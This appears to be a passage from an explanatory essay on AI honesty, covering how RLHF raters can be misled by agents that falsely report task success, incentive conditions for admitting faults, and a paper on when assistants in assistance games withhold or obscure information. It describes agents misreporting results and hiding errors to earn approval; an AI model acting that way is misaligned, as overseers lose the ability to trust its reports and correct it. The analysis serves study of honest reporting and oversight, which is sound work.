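It would be cheaper still to ask the agent whether the installation worked. Suppose half of its attempts succeed, and it always reports those correctly. After a failure, it falsely reports success with probability f. When the agent reports success, the probability that the installation really worked is

1/(1 + f).

If f is 0.1, this is 91 percent. If f is 1, it is 50 percent, which is what the rater would have guessed without asking. A rater who has learned to trust the agent at f = 0.1 will keep rewarding reports of success, and training can then raise f towards 1 before the rater notices. The agent's answer gives the rater more information only if something besides the rater's approval keeps the agent honest.

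Developers can train for honesty directly, as OpenAI did when it rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that a tool or input was missing. This works for training because the developer created the fault, so it knows the honest answer.

The developer usually doesn't know in advance what went wrong in an ordinary task. Suppose the model gives a separate account of its work and earns h points if a judge finds the account accurate. The judge exposes a false denial with probability d, and admitting a fault costs the model L points of its reward for the task itself. Admitting earns h − L and denying earns (1 − d)h, so honesty pays when

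d × h > L.

If h is 10 and the judge exposes one false denial in five, the model should admit a fault whenever doing so lowers its task reward by less than 2 points. If admissions never affect the task reward, L is zero, and even a small chance of exposure makes admitting the fault the better choice. But if the judge can never expose a denial, d is also zero, and the model earns the same reward whether it denies the fault or admits it.

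An automatic record of the agent's commands and their results can help the judge, as long as the agent can't edit it. The judge must also check admissions, because rewarding every admission would teach the model to admit to faults that never happened. This training can only reveal faults that the model can recognise and describe, which the summary critics often couldn't do.

### An aligned assistant that hides information

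The agents in these examples hide information because it earns them approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* considers whether an assistant without that motive would ever hide information. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows exactly what it is. Each may see only part of the situation.

The assistant should often show the person more. In one example, a machine has logging turned off, and the assistant's attempt to install CUDA works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it loses half a point on average, so the person is better off doing nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person can run the experiment only when the install succeeded, for an average gain of half a point. An assistant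 that shares the person's goal therefore makes errors visible, whereas RLHF can train an agent to hide them.

An action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a strictly more informative observation. Observation A is strictly more informative than observation B if the person could produce B from A, perhaps using random numbers, but not the reverse.

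Suppose someone asks for a list of CUDA versions to install. Four are available, but only one is compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which one, but it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. With the full list, the person has to guess and is right a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, the person always chooses the right one.

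Removing the three versions from the list counts as interference because someone who sees only the short list can't tell whether they were available. Someone with the full list could still cross out the same three. The paper proves that in a game like this one, the assistant interferes in every optimal pair of policies.

A rater who saw both lists might reasonably suspect the assistant of concealing something. To judge fairly, the rater would also need to know which versions were compatible. A rule that penalised every removal would train the assistant to be less helpful.

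### Comparing whole policies

Although each removal destroys information, the policy of removing exactly the incompatible versions conveys some. Someone who knows that the assistant always follows this policy can infer that every version still on the short list is compatible, which the full list wouldn't have told them.

The paper therefore also defines interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy has the same effects on the world but gives a strictly more informative observation to a person who knows which policy the assistant follows. The paper proves that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere in this sense.

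The main step of the proof replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one. The person can turn the richer observation back into the poorer one and then act as before. Since the assistant's effects on the world haven't changed either, the pair earns the same reward and is still optimal.

There may be infinitely many policies, so these replacements could go on forever. The proof avoids this by using a policy that, among the optimal ones, leaves the person with the least average uncertainty about the state. Such a policy exists because the set of optimal policies is closed and bounded and average uncertainty varies continuously across it. A strictly more informative policy would also be optimal, by the replacement argument, and would leave even less uncertainty, so no such policy can exist.

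The theorem doesn't guarantee that real people could use this policy, because they would need to know how the assistant behaves and might have to follow an unnatural convention. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant needs to learn whether someone prefers machines optimised for graphics processors or for ordinary processors, but both available machines are of the ordinary kind. The person and the assistant could agree beforehand that choosing the first machine means "graphics". If the person instead picks the machine they like, the assistant does best by disguising one of the two as a graphics machine to see which they choose.

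A simple conversation would often make this unnecessary. The paper proves that if the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, some optimal pair of policies includes no interfering actions. With the CUDA list, the assistant could show all four versions and mark the compatible one. But messages take time to read, and people can misunderstand them.

People's mistakes can give the assistant another reason to hold something back. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual reveals which is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better, so its reader expects the better setting to be worth 4. If the person follows the usual choice formula with β = 1, their average result is

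with the manual: ½ × 7 × σ(7) + ½ × 1 × σ(1) ≈ 3.86

with the summary: 4 × σ(4) ≈ 3.93.

The summary does slightly better than the manual. The paper suggests this is because people are more likely to misread a long manual, but length doesn't appear in the calculation. In the formula, people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and people who read the manual know when little is at stake. For someone more prone to error, with β at 0.1, the manual does better, at about 2.60 against about 2.39 for the summary, because this person chooses more carefully when they know that 7 points are at stake.
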